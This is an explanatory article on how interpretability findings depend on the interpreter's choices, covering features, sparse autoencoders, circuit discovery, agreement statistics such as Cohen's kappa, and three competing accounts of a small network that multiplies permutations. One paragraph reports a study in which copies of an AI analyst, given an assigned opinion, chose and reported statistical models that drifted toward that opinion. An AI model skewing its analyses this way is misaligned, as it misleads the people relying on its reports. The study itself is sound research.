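# How interpretability findings depend on who does the interpreting

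## Circuits, features and how agreement between observers is measured

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks to explain how they produce their output. A neural network is a program that turns input into output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training automatically sets the numbers in those steps, often billions of them, so even the developers do not know why a language model continues one sentence with "Paris" and another with "Rome". Researchers experiment on the network's parts and publish descriptions of what those parts do.

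The interpreter, meaning the person, team or AI system that examines the network, chooses which behaviour to study, which method to use and how to word the description. Two interpreters who choose different behaviours or methods may publish different accounts of the same network, and so may two who make the same choices but expect to find different things. Trained observers in medicine, psychology and biology also disagree, and researchers in those fields have developed ways to measure how much.

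### What researchers look at inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each component of the network produces numbers, called activations, for every token. Suppose one unit's activation is 0.1 at "dog" and 6.3 at "dogs", and is also high at "cars" and "children" but near zero at "car" and "child". An interpreter may then treat the unit as a feature, something in the activations that stands for a property of the text, and give it the feature label "plural nouns".

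Many features are spread across multiple units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. On this view, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the activations of many units.

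To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. At the token "dogs" it might rebuild the activations as 4.1 times entry 7,012 plus 2.7 times entry 388, with thousands of other entries at zero. The entries come with only numbers, and an interpreter later labels these two "animals" and "plural nouns". The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues note that when researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

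An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, for instance from "France" to the end of "The capital of France is". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to an interpreter, carries out a particular task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a small example. A model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it. The paper adds that this account is partial, since it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the attended token into a prediction.

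A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a model's activations. To probe for tense, one could collect a thousand sentences in the past and present tense, record the model's activations on each, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense. This does not show that the model uses that information, because a probe detects only correlation. A probe also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label examples of.

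Ablation and patching test whether a component affects a model's output. In ablation, the researcher removes the component's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to an average value. If removing a head stops the model from completing "ABABA" with "B", that head contributed to the completion. In patching, the researcher replaces the activation with one from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If inserting one component's activation shifts the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which country the sentence names.

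### From a task to a label

Sharkey and colleagues describe five steps for finding circuits. A study of how a model completes "The capital of France is" would follow these steps, and the interpreter makes decisions at each one.

The study begins with a task and data, so somebody has to write the prompts and decide whether to include only famous capitals, whether to phrase every prompt the same way, and whether to keep prompts that the model gets wrong. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the task is a human concept, and the network may not treat "naming capitals" as one job. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that, in earlier work with one automated search method, the circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour.

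The interpreter then decides what counts as a part. Most studies have used attention heads and the layers between them, while more recent ones use SAE features. An interpreter who uses an SAE also has to choose its size and training text. A small SAE may have one feature for cats where a larger one has separate features for Siamese and Persian cats. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, although SAEs trained on chat conversations did. An interpreter who used only the SAEs trained on general text could have concluded that the model has no such feature.

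Next comes the search for the parts that matter, usually by patching. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score of a component *k* as

Δ(*k*) = F(corrupted prompt, with *k*'s activation from the clean prompt) − F(corrupted prompt)

where F is some measure of the output. Let the clean prompt be about France, the corrupted prompt about Italy, and F the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If F is −4 on the Italy prompt, and rises to −1 when one head receives its activation from the France prompt, that head scores 3.

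The result depends on which corrupted prompt the interpreter picks. Swapping Italy for France identifies components that encode the country. A component that encodes only that the answer must be a city behaves the same way in both prompts, so it scores zero even if the model relies on it heavily. If the corrupted prompt were "The currency of France is", that component might get one of the highest scores.

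Which components an interpreter considers important also depends on the metric. For example, a component might raise the scores of all city names equally. Ablating it would leave the gap between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged but lower the probability of "Paris" relative to every word that is not a city. An interpreter who measures the gap in scores would therefore discard a component that one who measures probability would keep. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice between these two metrics can reverse the ranking of the important components.

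The interpreter then has to choose a threshold. The scores rarely fall into two clear groups, so a threshold of 0.5 might leave forty heads in the circuit and a threshold of 2 might leave five. Programs such as Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) can do the patching and pruning, but a person or an AI system still has to supply the task and the threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists seven settings for automated searches alone: the search objective, the method of ablation, the kind of corrupted text, the metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed that picks them. Published software offers several options for each.

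The last step, describing what each part does, has the loosest procedure. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers "rely on their intuition" to form a hypothesis about each component, then design an experiment to test it, and repeat until they are satisfied. Papers rarely describe this loop and mostly present only the final description. The wording of that description matters. A head that carries information from "France" to the end of the prompt could be called a "country head", a "capital-lookup head" or a "proper-noun copier". All three names fit the prompts in the study, but they imply different behaviour on "The longest river in France is" or "My friend Alice is".

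Finally, the interpreter tests the whole circuit, usually for faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full network does), minimality (whether it contains parts it does not need) and completeness (whether it leaves out parts that matter). The results depend on some of the same decisions as the earlier steps, since faithfulness scores vary with how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Papers tend to refer to "the" circuit for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) objects that other settings, prompts or inputs can yield different and equally valid circuits.

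### Expertise, expectations and tools

When two interpreters disagree, the cause may be what they know, what they expected to find, or the methods and settings they used. These causes are hard to separate because people acquire them together. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study language models, one that grew out of research on language processing and one that grew out of AI safety. Reading lists for newcomers to the safety community often begin in 2021 or 2022. By then the older community had learned that badly controlled probes could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. A researcher who doesn't know that result may leave out the control experiment, and a reader could then attribute the outcome to the tool rather than to a gap in the researcher's training.

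Experiments can separate the causes by holding some of them fixed, and social scientists have tried this on a large scale. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the estimates were clearly negative, 17% were clearly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The teams' expertise and prior attitudes, which the organisers had measured, together explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. Even after the organisers catalogued 107 decisions about the analysis, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained.

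That finding about prior attitudes is in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same data and found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. They argue that the original analysis hid this influence by controlling for the teams' design decisions, through which attitudes affected the results. Their statistical point is good, but the evidence for the influence looks weak. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the association to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

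AI analysts allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change an AI system's stated belief and nothing else. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave copies of one AI model the same data and question but varied one short paragraph of opinion. On the immigration question and three others, the copies reached different conclusions in line with the opinions. Each copy fitted a hundred statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as each copy decided what to try next, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap further. Some of the gap remained when the experimenters shuffled the data to remove any real effect. Of the 40 reports that expert reviewers checked, 31 passed review, meaning that two out of three reviewers found no major error.

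Miao and colleagues compare the size of this gap with the one among human teams, so the doubts about Borjas and Breznau's result also apply to that comparison. Those doubts do not affect the experiment on the AI analysts, which shows that expectations alone can be enough to make careful-looking analyses reach different conclusions, at least in a system whose instructions assign it an opinion. An interpreter working on a circuit makes the same two kinds of decision when choosing which component to examine next and which explanation to publish.

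In other studies of this design, results varied with the analysts' expertise and tools. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 report on several analysts working from the same medical data, reviews earlier cases. In a study of bias among football referees, the analysts in whom their peers had more confidence reached more similar results. In a neuroscience study, differences in software explained part of the variation in results. In the medical study itself, the only two analysts who used one uncommon type of regression worked at the same institute.

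### Agreement and correctness

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent observers reach the same judgement about the same items. Validity is the degree to which those judgements are correct. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) distinguish reliability, which compares raters with each other, from validity, which compares a rater with a gold standard. For a radiologist, the gold standard might be a biopsy. Interpretability research rarely has this kind of ground truth, an answer known independently of the interpreter.

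High agreement between raters (reliability) does not show that their labels are correct (validity). Suppose two raters look at the twenty texts on which a feature is most active and both label it "plural nouns". If the feature also responds, less strongly, to verbs such as "runs" and "eats" in texts neither rater saw, their shared label is wrong. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, warn about this case, in which raters share a systematic bias. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Two published accounts of a small network that multiplies permutations contradicted each other, and a later team concluded that both were partly right.

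Sharkey and colleagues write that interpreting a feature from the examples that activate it most "relies on human prior beliefs" and may lead interpreters to project familiar concepts onto a network that works with unfamiliar ones. The method also yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, so plausibility is poor evidence that a feature is real. They call it "commonplace" in the field for researchers to treat a hypothesis as a conclusion. Lan and colleagues read their review as a warning about "subjective interpretation", which is a fair summary, though somewhat broader than the original wording.

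The review's remedy is to test a description by using it to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, what will break after an ablation, or which odd input will fool the model. Researchers can also create ground truth by writing a simple program directly into a network's parameters and checking whether a method recovers it. This is the closest the field has to a definitive check, but it works on networks far simpler than those people want to understand.

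### Cohen's kappa

Let two raters judge the same 100 features as interpretable or not. The obvious measure is the share of features on which they give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who say yes to almost everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

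If both raters say yes to 80 of 100 features and no to 5, while rater A alone says yes to 8 and rater B alone to 7, they agree on 85. Rater A says yes 88 times and rater B 87 times, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the features and both say no on 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.781, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

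If the raters instead agree on yes 43 times and on no 42 times, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement is still 85%. Rater A said yes 51 times and rater B 50 times, so p_e is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

| | Mostly interpretable features | Evenly mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 80 | 43 |
| Both raters say no | 5 | 42 |
| Only rater A says yes | 8 | 8 |
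| Only rater B says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The raters disagreed equally often in both sets, but the agreement expected by chance differed, and so did the amount of agreement possible beyond chance. In an extreme example from Shankar and Bangdiwala, two raters both answered yes 90 times, never both answered no, and disagreed 10 times. Their raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is slightly below zero.

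Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out one complaint, that raters may say yes often because they correctly see that most items deserve a yes, and kappa gives them no credit for it. Gwet's AC1, in the last row of the table, estimates chance agreement differently and ranks the mostly interpretable set higher. Miao and colleagues chose AC1 because their expert reviewers passed most of the analyses, but the average agreement between pairs of reviewers was still only 0.30.

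But the low kappa does reflect real disagreement about which features to reject. In the mostly interpretable set, at least one rater rejected 20 features, and both raters rejected only 5 of those. This matters if the purpose is to find the features that make no sense, because one rater's rejections are a poor guide to the other's. Shankar and Bangdiwala mention an older proposal to report agreement on yes and on no separately, which for this set gives 0.91 and 0.40. Those two figures are more useful than any single coefficient, and the four raw counts are more useful still.

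Kappa depends on how often raters use each category, so comparing kappas from two studies means little unless the raters in both used the categories in similar proportions. Verbal scales obscure this problem. On the best-known scale, 0.31 is "fair" agreement and 0.70 is "substantial"; *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces this scale but cautions that it is only a guide.

### Scales, sets and free text

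Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If raters grade features as clear, partly clear or unclear, weighted kappa counts a split between "clear" and "unclear" as worse than a split between neighbouring grades. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, recommend weighted kappa for ordered scales. Their simulations suggest it needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of grades.

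Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, missing answers and any kind of answer for which a distance can be defined. It is calculated as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average distance between answers about the same item and D_e, the chance baseline, is usually the average distance between answers about different items. If two labels for the same feature are 0.3 apart on average and labels for different features are 0.9 apart, alpha is 0.67.

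Circuits are sets of components, and researchers usually compare them by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. For example, circuits made of heads {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} share two heads out of six, an overlap of 0.33. Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance, so a reader needs to know how many components there were to choose from. GPT-2 small, a language model often used in such work, has 144 attention heads, and two random sets of ten would overlap by only about 0.04 on average.

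Feature labels are the hardest to compare because an interpreter may write anything. Counting shared words does not measure agreement reliably. "Plural nouns" and "words for more than one thing" mean nearly the same but share no words, while "plural nouns" and "singular nouns" are opposites with a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in their words. A language model can judge closeness of meaning instead, but this adds another interpreter, with its own biases, to the measurement. Braylan and colleagues found that a poor distance function adds noise and makes raters look less consistent than they are. They also found that the acceptable level of alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function, so no common threshold exists.

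It is also unclear how much two labels must differ to count as a disagreement. "Plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" both cover "dogs", but only the first covers "children" and only the second covers "bus". Whether this difference is just imprecise wording or reflects competing explanations of the feature depends on how the feature responds to "children" and "bus", which can't be learned by comparing the labels. Many researchers therefore skip the comparison and compute a detection score, which measures how well a judge who sees only the label can predict which texts activate the feature.

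## Three accounts of a network that multiplies permutations

Three teams trained the same kind of very small network to multiply permutations and could run it on every possible input, but they published three different accounts of how it works. Disagreements about large language models are harder to explain because the interpreters have usually also studied different prompts, components or metrics.

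Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied that set-up and concluded that the network checks which of certain sets each permutation belongs to. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had observed real properties of the neurons but neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

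### The task and the network

A permutation is a way of reordering things. For five cards in a row, numbered 1 to 5, the permutation 2 4 1 5 3 means putting the card from position 2 first, then the card from position 4, and so on. There are 120 permutations of five cards. To multiply two of them, one applies the right-hand permutation first, then applies the left-hand one to the result. For example, if the right-hand permutation is 3 5 1 2 4, it puts the cards in that order. The left-hand permutation 2 4 1 5 3 then takes the cards in positions 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3, which gives 5 2 3 4 1. Applying them in the opposite order gives 1 3 2 4 5, so the order of multiplication matters. The 120 permutations, together with this multiplication, are called the group S5.

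The network receives a left permutation *a* and a right permutation *b*, and has to give the highest score to their product *ab*. It receives each permutation only as one of 120 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 2 4 1 5 3 has anything to do with cards. Between input and output is one layer of neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for *a* and one for *b*, adds them, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). It then raises or lowers each of the 120 scores in proportion to the result:

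score(*c*) = bias(*c*) + Σᵢ uᵢ(*c*) × ReLU(Lᵢ(*a*) + Rᵢ(*b*))

L and R are a neuron's left and right pre-activations, and u is its output weight. Explaining the network means explaining why each neuron has its particular 360 numbers in L, R and u, and why the neurons together produce the right answer for all 14,400 pairs.

### The matrix account

A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns +1 or −1 depending on whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another uses 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so one of the five dimensions is redundant, and removing it leaves 4×4 matrices called the standard representation. A representation that cannot be split up any further is called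 irreducible, and S5 has seven of these.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps, where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal of the result (the trace).

If *c* is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 leaves everything in place and its trace is as large as possible. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards left in place minus one, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

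The team had this algorithm in mind early on. In their acknowledgements, they credit a conversation at a party with sparking the project and with the link between representations and S5. Most of their tests follow Nanda's earlier work on networks that add numbers.

They tested the algorithm in four ways on one main network. The output scores correlated with the traces of the sign and standard representations (0.51 and 0.77) and with no others, and those two traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. These two representations also accounted for almost all of the numbers in the embeddings (the tables in which the network looks up *a* and *b*) and for 94% of the output weights. They could recover the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer with almost no error. Ablating the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the standard ρ(*ab*) raised the loss, a measure of error, from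 about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating only the parts that correspond to ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) did not raise it.

Step 2 is the weak point, because a neuron can only add two numbers and replace negative sums with zero, and it isn't obvious how such neurons multiply 4×4 matrices. The team worked out how the network multiplies in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In the neurons tied to the standard representation, ρ(*ab*) explained only 11.3% of the variation, ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) explained 77%, and about 12% remained unexplained. The team suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU.

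### The coset account

Stander and colleagues also noticed early that the network's numbers lined up with particular irreducible representations. They then found that the pre-activations of single neurons took only a few distinct values. One neuron, for example, had nearly the same left pre-activation for whole blocks of permutations.

The blocks turned out to be cosets. A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under multiplication, such as H1, the 24 permutations that leave card 1 in position 1. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset. Multiplying H1 on the right sorts all 120 permutations into five cosets of 24, according to which card comes first. H5 is the subgroup that leaves card 5 in position 5, and multiplying it on the left sorts the permutations by where card 5 ends up.

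The paper works through a neuron that uses H1 for the left permutation and H5 for the right one. Let *k* be the card that comes first in the left permutation, and let *j* be the position of card 5 in the right permutation. The left pre-activation is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for *k* = 1 to 5. The right pre-activation is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for *j* = 1 to 5. Their sums are:

| | *j* = 1 | *j* = 2 | *j* = 3 | *j* = 4 | *j* = 5 |
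|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *k* = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| *k* = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *k* = 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| *k* = 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when *j* = *k*. The right permutation moves card 5 to position *j*, and the left permutation then moves whatever is in position *k* to the front, so card 5 ends up first only if *j* and *k* are the same. In the example above, 3 5 1 2 4 has card 5 in position 2, and 2 4 1 5 3 begins with 2. The pre-activations of −2 and 2 cancel, and the product begins with 5.

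After the ReLU, the neuron is positive for ten of the 25 combinations, and in all ten card 5 is not first. Its output weights then lower the scores of the 24 answers that begin with 5. When the neuron is at zero, card 5 may or may not be first, because the ReLU also sets the ten negative sums to zero. Stander and colleagues argue that the network needs extra neurons to make up for this lost information, such as one with all the signs reversed. With a set of neurons for every card and every position, the network can identify any permutation by ruling out all the others.

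The evidence came from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on permutations of six items. For every neuron, the team searched all subgroups (156 in S5) for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. Over 99.2% of neurons matched some subgroup at least partly, and for most of them the values hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not match left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

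### One set of evidence, two readings

Stander and colleagues reinterpreted two of the four lines of evidence for the matrix account and failed to replicate the other two, except for the sign representation.

| Evidence for the matrix account | What the coset team found |
|---|---|
| Output scores correlate with traces | Same correlation, but they attribute it to counting shared cosets |
| Embeddings store representation matrices | No evidence except for the sign representation; the numbers do concentrate on certain representations, which they attribute to cosets |
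| Hidden neurons multiply the matrices | No evidence except for the sign representation |
| Ablating the relevant parts destroys performance | The same parts matter in the coset account; they did not repeat every ablation |

The traces could not settle which account was right, because a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that rise and fall with the trace, even if it never multiplies a matrix. In the standard representation, the trace for a candidate *c* is the number of positions in which *c* and the right answer have the same card, minus one. Each match is also a coset that contains both permutations, for instance "card 3 is in position 3".

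Recovering ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer is weaker evidence than it first appears, for a similar reason. Any network that gives the right answer must hold information about *ab* by that layer, whatever method it used.

The coset team also had evidence that they thought the matrix account could not explain. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, such as H1 and H2, the average was −0.2%, although such neurons often share a representation. The matrix account also does not predict the neurons' near-constant values within cosets.

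### The ρ-set account

Wu and colleagues started from the observation that each neuron draws on one irreducible representation, and asked which combination of the matrix entries it uses. For permutations of four cards, the matrices of the standard representation rotate and reflect a tetrahedron in three dimensions, rearranging its four corners. For five cards, they rearrange five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The team uses the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. They found that each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from such a set, and that a complete circuit covers every pair, which makes 25 pairs for the five corners.

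In terms of cards, there is one neuron for each position *p* and each card *q*. Let *k* be the position from which the left permutation fetches the card for *p*, and *j* the position to which the right permutation moves card *q*. The neuron's output is

ReLU(v*ₖ* − v*ⱼ*)

where v₁ to v₅ are five numbers that all 25 neurons share. The neuron in the table above is the one for position 1 and card 5, with v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4).

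The circuit works because of this sharing. As *p* and *q* run through all 25 combinations, so do *k* and *j*, so the 25 neurons produce the same 25 numbers for every input, in a different order. Ignoring a constant that is the same for all answers, the score of an answer is minus the sum of five of these outputs, one for each card it places. For the right answer, *j* equals *k* in all five cases, so the score is 0. For a wrong answer, the five differences v*ₖ* − v*ⱼ* add up to zero, because each v appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but they are not all zero. At least one of them is therefore positive and passes through the ReLU, so the wrong answer scores below 0. With these values of v, the closest wrong answer always scores 2 below the right one.

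The coset account lacks this step. It requires each neuron's two inputs to cancel in the right cases, but it does not require different neurons to use the same five values. If they did not, all five differences for a wrong answer could be negative, and without the extra sign-reversed neurons the wrong answer would tie with the right one. Wu and colleagues add that the coset account leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box.

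The team proved that, for the embedding of a single neuron, the two earlier observations together imply theirs. A neuron that draws on only one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. The values 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and the values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 are both constant on the cosets of H1, but the first set doesn't average to zero, so it mixes the standard representation with the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The coset account does not explain why networks avoid such mixtures.

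The new account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4×4 matrices, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across all the representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often the 2023 networks learned the representation.

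### Compact proofs

An account that sounds more complete may still be wrong, and Wu and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on their own judgement. They used compact proofs, which are guarantees about a network's accuracy that take less computation than trying every input. If an explanation captures how the network works, it should allow shortcuts in the calculation. The program that computes the guarantee works as follows:

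1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get those pairs right.

The resulting percentage is a lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, which makes the limit in step 3 large and the bound low. Under the ρ-set explanation, the lead is the same for every input, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network.

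The team trained 100 networks on S5. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. Their bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for roughly half. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Many of the failures occurred because the neurons did not share the same v or because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. The team therefore claims to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 show both of the properties in the earlier teams' looser descriptions.

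The 0% bound is only weak evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. A compact proof removes the interpreter's judgement from the scoring, but someone still has to translate a verbal description into an idealised network, and that translation is informal. Here Wu and colleagues, who proposed a competing account, did the translating, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They did make some allowance for the coset account, which does not mention the bias, by training separate networks without one for this test, and the bound was still 0%.

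### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Besides observing their networks, Stander and colleagues had also changed them in specific ways and checked whether accuracy responded as the coset account predicts. For example, swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin performance, because they store different cosets. Reversing the sign of both pre-activations should do no harm, because they still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. The results matched all three predictions.

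Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, meaning that they keep only the remainder after division by 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so the network cannot be using cosets in the way the account describes. The accuracies still followed the same pattern:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
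|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The most instructive test replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which reduced the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict. The ρ-set account explains it because ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 plus |*x*|/2, and the *x*/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons in a set. Only the |*x*|/2 terms remain, so using |*x*| instead of ReLU roughly doubles the useful signal.

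The interventions were real experiments with correct predictions, but they included no comparison with a network for which the account was known to be false. A reader could still easily have taken them as confirmation.

### What theory says about training

A later paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves what training should produce in a similar network for any finite group. Its main theorem is that, from a random start, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different representation). The neuron's coefficients on that representation also become rank one, so two directions are enough to describe the whole coefficient matrix. The output coefficients become proportional to the product of the two sets of input coefficients.

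Within their limited scope, these theorems favour the ρ-set account. The matrix account already included the claim that each neuron uses one representation, but the rank-one structure and the link between input and output weights are two of the regularities that Wu and colleagues had measured in trained networks. The paper by He and colleagues presents the rank-one structure as newly identified, overlooking those measurements.

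The theorems treat each neuron separately, however. They do not show that neurons share the same v or that their directions form the finite set that makes neurons constant on cosets. They also assume a simplified setup in which the network squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, trains on every possible pair, and produces scores that stay close to zero while the neurons converge on their representations. The proof that the finished network answers every pair correctly covers only groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, which excludes S5.

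The simplifications may affect which representations a network learns. In experiments on permutations of four items, He and colleagues found that neurons learned representations with larger matrices more often. But in the 50 ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations of five items (S5), the sign and standard representations were the most common, and none of the networks learned the largest one, which has 6×6 matrices.

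### Clock and pizza

The three teams disagreed about networks of the same design, but the researchers who first reported different algorithms for modular addition were studying networks that differed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Nanda and colleagues found small transformers that place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, an algorithm later called the clock. Zhong and colleagues then found that other training settings led to a different algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two points.

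On an ordinary clock face, the clock algorithm adds 3 and 5 by turning the hand through both angles, which brings it to 8. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between 3 and 5, which lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint between 2 and 6 lies in the same direction, and all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. This fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently. Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in one network.

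McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

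This works exactly only if the modulus has suitable factors, so the paper introduces approximate cosets. Suppose a neuron's response is a wave that repeats 11 times between 0 and 66. In addition modulo 66, the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, the wave does not quite line up, so the response is strongest at 0, slightly weaker at 6 and 61, and weaker again at 12 and 55. The numbers with a positive response form an approximate coset. Several waves of different frequencies together identify the answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

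The evidence covers many settings, moduli and network depths. After rescaling, first-layer neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks look alike. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy in most of the settings tested, although the later layers of transformers needed additional terms.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with either a list or a queue. On that view, clock and pizza are still different implementations, and whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the interpreter includes. In the permutation dispute, by contrast, Wu and colleagues reached agreement by adding detail that both earlier accounts had left out.

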